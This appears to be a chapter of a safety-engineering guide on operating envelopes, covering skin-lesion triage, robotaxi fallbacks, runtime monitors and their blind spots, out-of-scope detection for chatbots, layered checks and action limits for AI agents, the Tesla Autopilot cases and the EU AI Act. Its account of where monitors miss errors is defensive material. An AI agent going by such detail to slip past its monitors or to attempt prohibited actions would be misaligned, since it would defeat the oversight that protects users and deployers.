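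The skin-lesion company does something similar. A doctor already reads every output, so another quick look at the same screen would add little. It replaces the row for skin type with this one:

| Attribute | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Skin type | The five lighter types; the darkest type only if a dermatologist also assesses the photograph, without seeing the tool's suggestion | The darkest type without that assessment |

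The clinic makes an urgent referral if either the dermatologist or the tool classifies the case as urgent. The hazard remains a 2B until the company has measured how many cancers both miss. The dermatologist's review stays in place at least until the tool passes the test on 200 cancers.

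## Detecting and handling exits from the envelope

The skin-lesion company's envelope excludes pictures with pen marks, but the tool will still suggest a referral for one unless something stops it. Handling an envelope exit takes five steps:

1. Observe the conditions that the envelope mentions, such as rainfall or the model of camera.
2. Decide whether they are still inside.
3. Choose a fallback that suits the exit.
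4. Reach a safe state, in which the system can stay without causing new harm.
5. Decide when to resume.

Some exits can be predicted. Fog usually thickens over minutes, so a car that must not drive with visibility below 100 metres can slow down at 200 metres and look for a place to stop. The car also needs a separate limit for setting off again. If it stopped at 10 mm of rain an hour and resumed at 9.9, it might stop and start repeatedly, so its developer might make it wait until the rain has stayed below 7 mm an hour for ten minutes.

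A sudden exit leaves no such margin. If a lorry sheds its load and the driver of an automated car needs ten seconds to take over, the car covers about 300 metres in that time at 110 km/h, and it has to respond to the hazard itself until the driver takes over.

The hardest exits are those the system can't sense. A car can measure rain, but it has no instrument that detects when the police have taken control of a road. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a Waymo car that tried to drive past a "traffic break" on Interstate 280. California patrol cars create these breaks by weaving slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, so that nobody passes. Hogan was also confused on first encountering a traffic break, but slowed down and stayed behind. Whether or not Waymo's envelope included traffic breaks, the car had to recognise this one before any fallback could start.

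Hogan also asks what would happen if a police diversion sent a robotaxi onto a highway that it isn't allowed to use. The car could easily detect from its map that it was leaving its operating envelope, but it couldn't stay inside without disobeying the police.

For the skin-lesion tool, ordinary code can check the camera's model and software version and the patient's date of birth with very few errors. Pen marks and tattoos appear only in the picture, so the company needs a second model to look for them, and that model will make mistakes.

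### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | Example | What it depends on | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | A robotaxi pulls over | A safe place to stop | The car blocks an ambulance |
| Restrict | A robot slows down in a dim corridor | Evidence that the slower mode is safe there | Speed wasn't the problem |
| Refuse | The skin-lesion tool gives no suggestion | Someone else who can do the job | The patient waits longer |
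| Hand over | A car asks its driver to steer | A person who is alert and has enough time | The driver takes over too late |

Whether stopping is the safest choice depends on where the system stops and for how long. *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a driver who sat behind two motionless Waymo cars at an intersection for 50 minutes before calling the police. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that robotaxis idling in holiday traffic in San Francisco in July 2026 ran out of power and blocked the road for hours. Those cars stopped because their batteries died, but a deliberate stop in the same place would have caused much the same jam. A safe state also has to last as long as the problem does, and a car waiting with its systems on drains its battery.

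Other systems can't simply stop. An aircraft that loses sight of the runway has to climb away and try again. A bank's agent that stops halfway through a transfer may have taken money from one account without paying it into the other, so its fallback should be to complete or reverse the transfer.

Refusal and handover both rely on people. Refusal works for the skin-lesion tool as long as doctors keep up their skill at examining moles without it. A handover needs more preparation, since the person has to understand a situation that the system has just failed to handle.

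Waymo's freeway service shows how hard it is to decide when to resume operating after an exit. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that November's halt was the second in the state this year. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, the regulator acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite Waymo's corrective actions and restrictions. In hindsight, Waymo resumed too early after the first halt. To guard against this, a developer can write down, before any exit happens, the evidence it will require to resume, for example that the car must pass 200 staged lane closures without an error. A vaguer condition would be easy to treat as met once the halted service is losing money every day.

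### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues, whose runway-finding model was wrong on 20% of 2,212 test pictures, also built three monitors to reject pictures that the system shouldn't rely on:

- An envelope monitor takes the aircraft's position and tilt from other sensors and compares them with the limits of the landing cone.
- An out-of-distribution monitor rejects a picture if its brightness, or another of the properties they used to judge resemblance, is extreme by the standards of the training pictures.
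- A model-scope monitor looks inside the network, at the numbers in the last layer before the output. It rejects the answer if they fall outside the ranges recorded when the model was right about training pictures.

The first two columns of figures below are shares of all the test pictures. The last column follows from them.

| Monitors in use | Wrong answers let through | Right answers rejected | Error rate among accepted pictures |
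|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Envelope | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model-scope | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors cut undetected errors roughly in half by rejecting 41% of the pictures. Rejecting 41% at random would have reduced undetected errors to about 12%, so most of the improvement came from using the model less. Only the model-scope monitor did much better than chance, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

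This comparison is a little unfair to the envelope monitor. If an aircraft is banked too steeply, rejecting the picture is correct even when the model happens to find the runway, because nobody has shown that it can do so reliably at such angles. The scoring still counts these rejections against the monitor, and they make up about half of the right answers that the three monitors rejected.

The monitors also miss different problems. When Dario and colleagues added heavy speckle to the pictures, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected every one, but the model-scope monitor caught only about 6% of the model's errors. The model-scope monitor relies on the network's internal numbers, which the speckle disrupts. With a moderate blur, the out-of-distribution monitor caught only 16% of the errors. The envelope monitor can't detect speckle or blur because neither changes the aircraft's position.

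Dario and colleagues conclude that the combined system rejects too much for safety-critical use. But they judged each picture separately, and a real landing produces many. A system could wait for several rejections in a row before acting, which would remove some false alarms but delay the response to a real exit.

### A score based on current conditions

An inside-or-outside verdict gives no indication of how close a system is to trouble. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, calculate a confidence score that changes with the conditions. Their example is a car that parks itself after the driver gets out. They build the score in five steps:

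1. Start from a hazard, such as the car failing to detect a pedestrian.
2. Use a fault tree to trace it back to conditions that could contribute, including rain, fog, poor light and speed.
3. Divide each condition into measurable bands. Fog has five, the worst being visibility below 60 metres, and heavy rain starts at 7.7 mm an hour.
4. Turn the tree into a Bayesian network, which is a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Experts supply the first estimates, and simulated drives can refine them.
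5. Add variables for the quality of the training data, the adequacy of the testing and the model's own uncertainty. To estimate the last of these, run the model several times with random parts switched off and measure how much its answers vary.

During a drive, the car computes P(q | e) = P(q, e) / P(e), the probability that a statement q is true given the car's current measurements e. For example, q could be the statement that the detector is reliable enough. If rain starts, this probability changes.

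This makes the limits easier to justify, because each one comes from a hazard. It also suits gradual exits, since a falling score can prompt the car to slow down before it has to stop. But somebody still has to choose the score at which the car stops. The evidence so far is also limited. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran the method in a driving simulator while a script changed the weather. They showed that it produces scores, but reported no rates of missed exits or false alarms.

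They also used simulated drives to learn more precise boundaries, but the resulting rules contradict each other. One rule puts speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the envelope. Another, with the same limits on light, fog and sun angle, puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if the rain is below a certain level. A car at 60 km/h could therefore be classed as both inside and outside. Learned boundaries need a consistency check as much as handwritten ones.

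### Rejecting requests that are out of scope

For a chatbot, the most important condition is often the request itself. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) tried to detect out-of-scope text from a language model's internal activity. Each layer of the model turns the text into a long list of numbers. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, breaks these numbers down into features that people can often name, such as "terms related to business acquisitions".

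Shaheen and Mendelson keep the ten strongest features in each layer. Using only in-scope texts, they count how often feature i in one layer appears with feature j in the next to estimate the probability p(j | i). A new text's score is the average of −log p(j | i) over its pairs of features, so unusual combinations raise the score. A developer can reject any text that scores above a chosen threshold. The method needs no examples of out-of-scope requests and no retraining of the language model.

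The tests used two small models from 2024, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The table gives the share of legitimate texts that the system would reject if the developer set the threshold to catch 95% of out-of-scope texts. The baseline compares the model with a copy trained further on in-scope text.

| In scope | Out of scope | New method, 2B / 9B | Baseline, 2B / 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
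| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews from IMDB | 62% / 34% | 1% / 2% |
| One category of news | The other three categories | 3–51% / 31–59% | 67–80% / 70–79% |
| Five kinds of request, such as playing music | Weather and restaurant bookings | 15% / 32% | 15% / 9% |
| 150 narrowly defined kinds of request | Anything else | 83% / 48% | 56% / 64% |

The last row is probably the closest to a real customer-service agent, which might handle lost cards but not loans. With the smaller model, catching 95% of the out-of-scope requests would mean turning away five out of six customers whose requests were in scope. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to features that are too coarse to separate such similar requests. The larger model did better in this case but worse on the five kinds of request, so using a larger model doesn't reliably fix the problem.

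Some of the errors are disagreements about where the boundary lies. When business news was in scope, one of the technology articles that the method failed to reject was about Intel's profits, and many readers would call it business news too. Improving the monitor won't resolve such cases, so the envelope's author has to decide whether they are in scope.

Shaheen and Mendelson recommend combining the method with other filters, and with human review where the stakes are high. They also warn that it could wrongly reject some groups of users more than others. A request can be on topic without being permitted. For example, "refund me $5,000" is an ordinary customer-service request, so the agent still needs a spending cap.

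### Three layers for agents

An agent can accept a suitable request and then find that conditions differ from those the user assumed. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong et al., 2026) proposes checking an agent's work at three stages. The user layer checks the plan against the user's intent and the organisation's policies before the agent observes anything. The operational layer checks whether current conditions are inside the envelope. The functional layer controls each action as it happens, for example by limiting the force of a robot's arm.

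In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods. The user layer would reject a plan that took the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. The operational layer detects that a clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, so it cancels that visit and notifies the caregiver. The corridor to Room 12 is dim but inside the envelope if the robot moves slowly. When a resident steps into the corridor, the functional layer makes the robot wait. In Room 18 someone has moved the furniture, so the functional layer sends an updated map to the operational layer for a new decision.

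Besides approving or rejecting, the operational layer sets how independently the agent may act, which tools it may use and how long it may continue before the next checkpoint. If conditions get worse, it has to tighten these limits, and it can order the robot into a minimal risk condition, the driving standards' term for a safe state after an exit or failure. Cancelling the visit to one room is a much better fallback than stopping the robot, because two residents still get their visit.

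The envelope also includes rules about privacy, access and authority, so a robot that could physically cross a crowded corridor may still have to stay out of it at certain hours. The same estimate of conditions always produces the same verdict, which lets an auditor replay a decision. However, the verdict will be wrong if the estimate is wrong.

Bensalem and colleagues claim that no single layer can make such an agent safe, and that three is the minimum. They argue as follows:

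1. The plan needs approval before the agent acts, because some actions can't be undone.
2. Nobody can confirm the state of Room 15 until the robot observes it.
3. Nobody can confirm that a movement is safe until the robot is making it.

This is a convincing case against relying on one check at one moment, such as a filter on the user's instructions. It is less convincing as a case for three separate layers, because one program could run checks at all three moments. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a program would contain three hidden layers, which auditors couldn't test separately. The point about auditing is good, but the reply makes the claim true partly by definition, since any single program that worked would count as three layers.

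The proof also rules out worst-case guarantees as too restrictive to be practical, but some systems can work within them. A refund agent with a $50 cap has no physical arm to control, and the cap holds regardless of the state of the world. The third layer may add little for such an agent. The proof also doesn't show that three layers are enough.

Bensalem and colleagues illustrate the combined effect with invented but plausible probabilities. If the user layer's guarantee holds in 95% of runs, the operational layer's in 94% of those, and the functional layer's in 96% of the runs where the first two hold, then all three hold in 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 86% of runs. A broken guarantee won't always hurt anyone, but at least one breaks in about one run in seven, which is a high rate for a care home.

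Bensalem and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that all three layers succeed, for when nobody knows how the layers' failures are related. With overall success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%, the bound is 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 77%. If worn sensors cut the operational layer's rate from 90% to 75%, the bound falls to 62%, and raising both other layers to 99% brings it back only to 73%. A developer therefore can't fully make up for a poor exit detector by improving the other layers. The layers may also fail together if they all use the same language model. Bensalem and colleagues ran no experiments on the design, and they consider measuring these probabilities for a real agent an open problem.

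### False alarms at the clinic

The skin-lesion company adds a monitor that looks for pen marks, tattoos and other excluded conditions. When it flags a picture, the tool withholds its suggestion. Suppose that the clinics take 10,000 pictures a month and 500 of them are outside the envelope. The monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
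| Outside the envelope | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Inside the envelope | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

Only 49% of the flags are right (450 out of 925). The monitor is fairly accurate, but pictures inside the envelope outnumber those outside by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If the clinics became more careful and only 100 pictures were outside, the monitor would raise 585 flags and 15% would be right.

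If each flag takes three minutes to handle, the clinics need about 46 hours of staff time a month, including 24 hours for false alarms. Some flags, such as those for pen rings, are easy to resolve. For the others, a doctor has to assess the mole without the tool. The company should budget for this time, because busy staff will probably start to ignore the flags if about half of them are wrong.

The company should also count false alarms separately for each skin type. Few of the training pictures show the darkest skin, so a monitor that looks for unfamiliar pictures may often flag patients with this skin type. A badly chosen monitor could therefore exclude these patients even though the company decided not to.

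The company can't claim that the tool makes suggestions only inside its envelope. At these rates, about one in 180 of the pictures that receive a suggestion is outside (50 out of 9,075). Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. The company has decided that at most 1% of cancers may get past both the tool and the doctor. If cancer is equally common inside and outside the envelope, the 50 outside pictures that the monitor missed contain 0.5% of all cancers. Even if the tool misses every one of these cancers, doctors who catch half of them would let through 0.25% of all cancers, a quarter of the limit. Without the monitor, all 500 outside pictures would receive suggestions, and the same calculation gives 2.5%, which is over the limit.

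The safety claim therefore depends on the monitor's 90% catch rate, which is an estimate. If the company measured it on 100 excluded pictures and the monitor caught 90, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 82%. The monitor would then miss about 88 pictures a month, which could use up nearly half of the allowance.

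## Foreseeable use outside the envelope

Monitors and fallbacks help when conditions change around a system. But people also choose to use systems in conditions the developer didn't design them for, and the developer can often predict this use. A well-documented case is Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls the car's speed while the driver supervises. In the manual, Tesla restricted it to highways with no cross traffic, but drivers could switch it on almost anywhere the car could detect lane markings.

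### Two similar crashes

In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but can't make rules, recommended that Tesla and five other car makers restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. The other five replied with plans, but Tesla never officially responded. The board also asked NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, to develop a way to verify these restrictions. NHTSA said it did not intend to, but would act if it found a defect.

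Almost three years later, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died too. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* counts 34 side roads and driveways along the surrounding five miles, which put the road clearly outside Autopilot's operational design domain (ODD). The driver had switched on automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At the car's speed, the first reminder to hold the wheel would have come after about 25 seconds.

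The investigators named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause. They listed Tesla's failure to restrict the system as a contributing factor, along with NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check for such restrictions.

### Does a stated limit transfer responsibility?

Tesla told the investigators that design-domain limits don't apply to driver-assistance systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It added that Autopilot was safe on undivided roads too, as long as the driver stayed attentive. Spelled out, the argument for holding the driver responsible runs roughly as follows:

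1. The company states where it designed the feature to work.
2. The driver therefore knows the limit.
3. The driver can respect it, by leaving the feature off or by taking over.
4. Someone who knowingly takes an avoidable risk is responsible for the harm that results.
5. So the driver, and not the company, is responsible for a crash outside the limit.

A 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, is a good test of this argument. George McGee was using Autopilot on a two-lane rural road when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His car ran a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, which struck two pedestrians, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee accepted that watching the road was his job and that he had known the car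 wouldn't stop at stop signs.

That supports the third and fourth steps, but the second is weaker. The two sides disputed whether McGee had read the manual, and a driver can know to pay attention without knowing that the feature isn't meant for the road they're on. The third step also assumes that people can supervise a machine that rarely needs correcting. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) cites research showing that people do this badly.

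The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise that only one party can be responsible. Even if McGee was careless, Tesla may have been careless too. And even if a driver accepts some risk by ignoring a manual, the two pedestrians had not agreed to any.

The opposing argument treats the exit as a hazard of the design:

1. The developer knows, or could easily find out, that people use the system outside its envelope.
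2. This use can lead to harm.
3. The developer could prevent it at a reasonable cost.
4. Developers should reduce known hazards so far as is reasonably practicable, even when a user's choice helps to create them.
5. So a developer that leaves the exit open has left a hazard in the design.

The third step distinguishes a car from a kitchen knife. A knife maker can foresee stabbings but can't design a knife that prevents them. The NTSB pointed out that systems like Autopilot can identify the type of road. McGee's car evidently did, because Autopilot limited its speed to 45 mph off the highway until he overrode the limit with the accelerator.

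Tesla's best reply is that a restriction could do more harm than good. If Autopilot helps attentive drivers on country roads, blocking it there would take that help away. Checking whether it would do more harm than good requires crash rates for similar drivers on the same kinds of road, with and without Autopilot, which Tesla's data can't easily provide. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that Tesla largely receives crash data only when an airbag or similar device fires, and that airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police.

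Even if Tesla is right about responsibility, an auditor shouldn't give it credit for the limit in the manual. If the driver decides where to use the system, the limit is advice, and the risk assessment has to include the roads where drivers actually use it.

### What the regulator found

NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after eleven incidents in which Teslas using Autopilot's steering had encountered stationary emergency vehicles. A year later it wrote that operating a car in an unintended manner doesn't necessarily rule out a defect, as Fortune (2022) reported. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation, covers 956 crashes. The agency set aside 489 of them, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot wasn't fully in use. The rest fell into three groups:

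| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver cancelled automatic steering, apparently without noticing | 111 |

The first group included 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died. For 109 of the group's collisions, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of those it was visible for at least five seconds. The drivers had nevertheless satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention. NHTSA concluded that the gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do had "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

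The counts are stronger evidence for better attention checks than for limits on where drivers can use Autopilot. NHTSA described the low-grip crashes as outside Tesla's recommendations, but it didn't report how many of the 211 collisions happened on the wrong kind of road. The case for restricting Autopilot by road type rests mainly on individual crashes such as the two in Florida. The counts also come without mileage data, so they can't show whether Autopilot makes crashes more or less likely overall.

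### The recall and what followed

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all those it had built for the US market with Autopilot's steering feature. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) states that the feature's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It also says that Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and issued the recall to resolve the investigation.

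The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts, more checks on attention and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. Drivers could still use the feature off the highway, but the checks there became stricter near traffic lights and stop signs. The NTSB had recommended preventing use outside the envelope, but Tesla chose to supervise it more closely.

By January 2026, about 98.8% of the cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It is less clear how well the update works. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter sent five months after the recall, lists 20 crashes in updated cars, with some in each of the three groups. When the agency's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began. The crashes show that the update didn't eliminate the risk, but without a mileage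 figure we can't tell from them whether it reduced the risk.

The Key Largo case went to a jury in 2025. The judge had ruled that jurors could find Autopilot defective partly because it worked on roads it wasn't designed for (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). The jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技, 2026), and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla (2025) moved to overturn the verdict, arguing that the car wasn't defective, that it had given extensive warnings and that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. The judge denied the motion in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). In July, three state attorneys general asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce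 the punitive damages.

Tesla has a fair point about causation, though a design can contain a hazard that didn't cause a particular crash. The plaintiffs' own experts agreed that blocking Autopilot on that road wouldn't have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have been distracted by his phone anyway. In another fatal crash, in Texas, the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

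Tesla has since dropped the steering feature from new cars, a decision that InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot* links to a California ruling on deceptive marketing. The dispute over limits has moved to Full Self-Driving, the company's more capable system. Electrek reports that NHTSA's investigation of how that system handles reduced visibility has reached the stage that typically precedes a recall. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three more fatal US crashes in which Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was reportedly engaged, and question how much the public can learn from the redacted federal records.

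### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to consider some uses outside the limits they state. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants and many AI-based medical devices. Cars come under separate vehicle rules, so most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems wouldn't apply directly to Autopilot.

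The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions. The definition covers sales material and public statements as well as the instructions, so a provider can't advertise one envelope and document another. This matters for companies like Tesla, which once aired a commercial in which the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", although there is no evidence that McGee saw it.

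Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers have to evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. They should first remove or reduce these risks through design, then add controls for any that remain. They should also give users information and, where appropriate, training.

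However, the Act's requirement to adopt risk-management measures refers back to the risks of intended use, while foreseeable misuse appears in a separate item on the list. Read literally, the Act might require a provider to evaluate a misuse but not to design against it. A provider would be unwise to rely on that reading, because the Act also requires human oversight that aims to minimise the risks of foreseeable misuse.

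The instructions for use must cover, among other things:

- the intended purpose;
- the system's accuracy and the conditions that could affect it;
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may create risks;
- performance for particular groups of people, where appropriate;
- the input data the system needs, where appropriate;
- the human oversight measures and the maintenance the system requires.

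A well-written operating envelope supplies much of this. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must then follow the instructions.

A deployer can also become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants takes on the provider's duties for that tool. The chatbot's original provider normally has to help with information and technical access, but if it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, it no longer has that duty, and some responsibility shifts to the employer.

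Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. On that timetable, the rules on risk management, instructions and changes of purpose don't yet apply in December 2026. The bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, the duties for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and some transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, since August 2026. Auditors should check these dates against the current legal text.

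The postponement makes little difference to the skin-lesion company. If it sells its tool in the EU, the existing medical-device regulation already requires it to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

### Grading the misuse

"Foreseeable" covers everything from a rare prank to something that half the users do every day. An auditor can sort these cases into three grades, each with a different main response:

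| Grade | How to recognise it | Main response | Skin-lesion example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote misuse | No known cases, and people would have to go out of their way | A warning | A vet photographs a dog's mole |
| Predictable error | People leave the envelope by mistake, in a way the developer can anticipate | A technical restriction | A nurse photographs a 17-year-old |
| Common practice | Ordinary users do it regularly because it helps them | A redesign, and a wider envelope if tests support it | Nurses use the tool when no doctor is free |

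More severe potential harm can justify a stronger mitigation. If an unlikely misuse could kill someone and a restriction has little downside, the developer should add the restriction. A warning is a poor mitigation for common misuse, because users have usually seen it already. McGee's car had suspended Autopilot for inattention 23 times in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and kept using Autopilot.

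A misuse can also move up a grade as evidence accumulates. After the Williston crash, an auditor could no longer grade the use of Autopilot on roads with cross traffic as remote. To choose between the other two grades, the auditor would need to know how often drivers used it there. The NTSB noted that Tesla's stored driving data could show how common misuse was, and criticised NHTSA for not evaluating this. An auditor should ask for such records before accepting a developer's grade.

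Widening the envelope requires as much evidence as defining the first one. If a third of Autopilot's miles were on country roads, that would be a good reason to build a system for those roads, but it wouldn't show that the existing system was safe there. Until a redesigned system has passed its tests, the developer should restrict use outside the current envelope.

The skin-lesion company's main protection against overreliance is to hide the tool's suggestion until a doctor has saved a referral decision. The company finds that this protection fails in 12 of its 40 clinics, where nurses regularly save the decision under a doctor's login because the doctor is busy, and tell the patient the result before any doctor has looked.

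Another warning would probably achieve little. The company could require a fingerprint for each decision, but a hurried doctor might just press the sensor and leave. So it designs a different procedure, in which the nurse takes the photograph and a doctor decides from it later the same day. The proposed row is:

| Attribute | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Review | A doctor decides first, in person or from the photograph, then reads the output before anyone tells the patient | Any case in which someone else makes the first decision or the patient hears the result early |

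A doctor who sees only a photograph can't feel the mole or check the rest of the patient's skin, and may miss more cancers. The company therefore tests the procedure before it adopts the row. In the meantime, it uses the fingerprint check to block shared logins and looks for decisions that doctors save suspiciously fast.

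## The evidence an auditor needs

Evidence can support or refute the claim that a tool is safe within its operating envelope. In *Trail of Bits’s Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, Khlaaf argues that audits should examine such claims instead of measuring systems against accepted benchmarks, because a benchmark may be unrelated to what the developer claims.

For the skin-lesion tool, the claim has five parts, and it fails if any one of them is false:

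| Part of the claim | How it could be false | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The envelope matches real use | Clinics photograph moles with phones | Usage records from every clinic, and visits to some |
| The developer looked for hazards throughout the envelope | Nobody considered patients with dozens of moles | A hazard list that covers every row of the envelope, and the names of the people who compiled it |
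| The mitigations work | Doctors copy the tool's suggestion anyway | Trials that measure the harm with and without each mitigation |
| The system handles exits | The monitor misses pen marks | Staged exits, with the catch rate, the false alarms and what staff did next |
| The tested system is the deployed one | The company retrained the model after the test | Versions and settings from live machines, compared with the test records |

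A good benchmark score can help with only the third part. The first part is easy to neglect because the evidence for it comes from users. For example, stored driving data could have shown where drivers switched on Autopilot.

Safety engineers set out the whole argument in a safety case, a document that links a main claim to the evidence for it. Khlaaf notes that the US Food and Drug Administration requires one from makers of infusion pumps. She considers the full process too rigorous for AI systems whose failure wouldn't be critical.

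Somebody also has to decide how much risk counts as safe. Khlaaf wants legislators and regulators to help set the limit, since otherwise the developers' own limits apply. The skin-lesion company chose its own limit, which allows 1% of cancers to be missed by both the tool and the doctor, so an auditor should ask whether anyone else agreed to it.

### A standard form for AI agents

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for such claims. It is a working draft from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, and its lead author is a former acting head of a US bank regulator. US banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on model risk in April 2026, so banks have no official format to follow.

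A profile describes one deployment: a particular model with its tools, permissions, settings and owner. It defines the deployment's boundary along four axes:

| Axis | What the bank records | Example: an agent that reviews money-laundering alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | How much the agent does alone, from T0 (suggestions only) to T4 (no approval at the time) | T2: works through the whole alert, but an analyst approves the outcome |
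| Operational design domain (ODD) | The task, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure | Retail alerts about rapid movement of funds, or deposits that customers split to avoid reporting rules |
| Action classes | Permitted and prohibited actions, from twelve classes | May read, analyse, draft and recommend; may not close a case, file a report, freeze an account or contact anyone |
| Control envelope | The safeguards around the agent, from a list of 55 | Analyst approval, read-only access to customer data, a record that preserves the evidence |

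"Control envelope" here means the safeguards, not the operating conditions. In the draft's notation, the scope of a deployment D is S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C), where T is the tier, O the ODD, A⁺ and A⁻ the permitted and prohibited actions, and C the controls. The complete profile, P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}, adds the evidence (E), the floors (F), the conditions under which the claim stays valid (V) and the issuer's details (I).

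Each axis gives the auditor tests that the agent can fail. The claim about actions fails if the agent's login would let it close a case, even if it has never tried. The claim about the domain fails if the agent keeps working after it receives an alert about terrorist financing, which is outside the example's domain. The auditor also tests autonomy, which the compliance rule for the Agent Operational Envelope leaves out.

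The twelve action classes run roughly from easy to hard to undo. Reading a file is at the easy end, and moving money, filing a legal report and creating further agents are near the hard end. Several agents may also be able to do together what none can do alone. For example, one might retrieve account details, another prepare a payment and a third submit it. The profile has to list the combined action, and testers have to test the whole group.

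### Floors, sources and levels

A floor is a pass-or-fail condition that good results elsewhere can't offset. The alert-review agent has four:

- It never attempts a prohibited closure, filing or customer contact.
- It never invents a fact in a draft.
- It recognises cases outside its domain at or above a required rate.
- It handles customer data correctly.

The word "attempts" makes the first floor strict. The agent fails if it tries to file a report, even if the control works and the software blocks the filing. The bank then can't issue the profile, however many alerts the agent reviewed correctly.

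The profile also records whether somebody measured each fact, read it from the system's settings, took it from a signed document or only vouched for it, or whether there is no evidence at all. When sources conflict, the profile has to show it. For example, the bank's policy may state that the agent has read-only access when its login also allows it to write.

There are three levels of assurance:

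| Level | Who runs the tests | What the bank can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Asserted | Nobody | This is what we believe we have deployed |
| 2, Validated | The bank, on its own system | We found no critical control failure under the conditions we tested |
| 3, Verified | A qualified independent assessor, on the bank's system | The same, but somebody else ran the tests |

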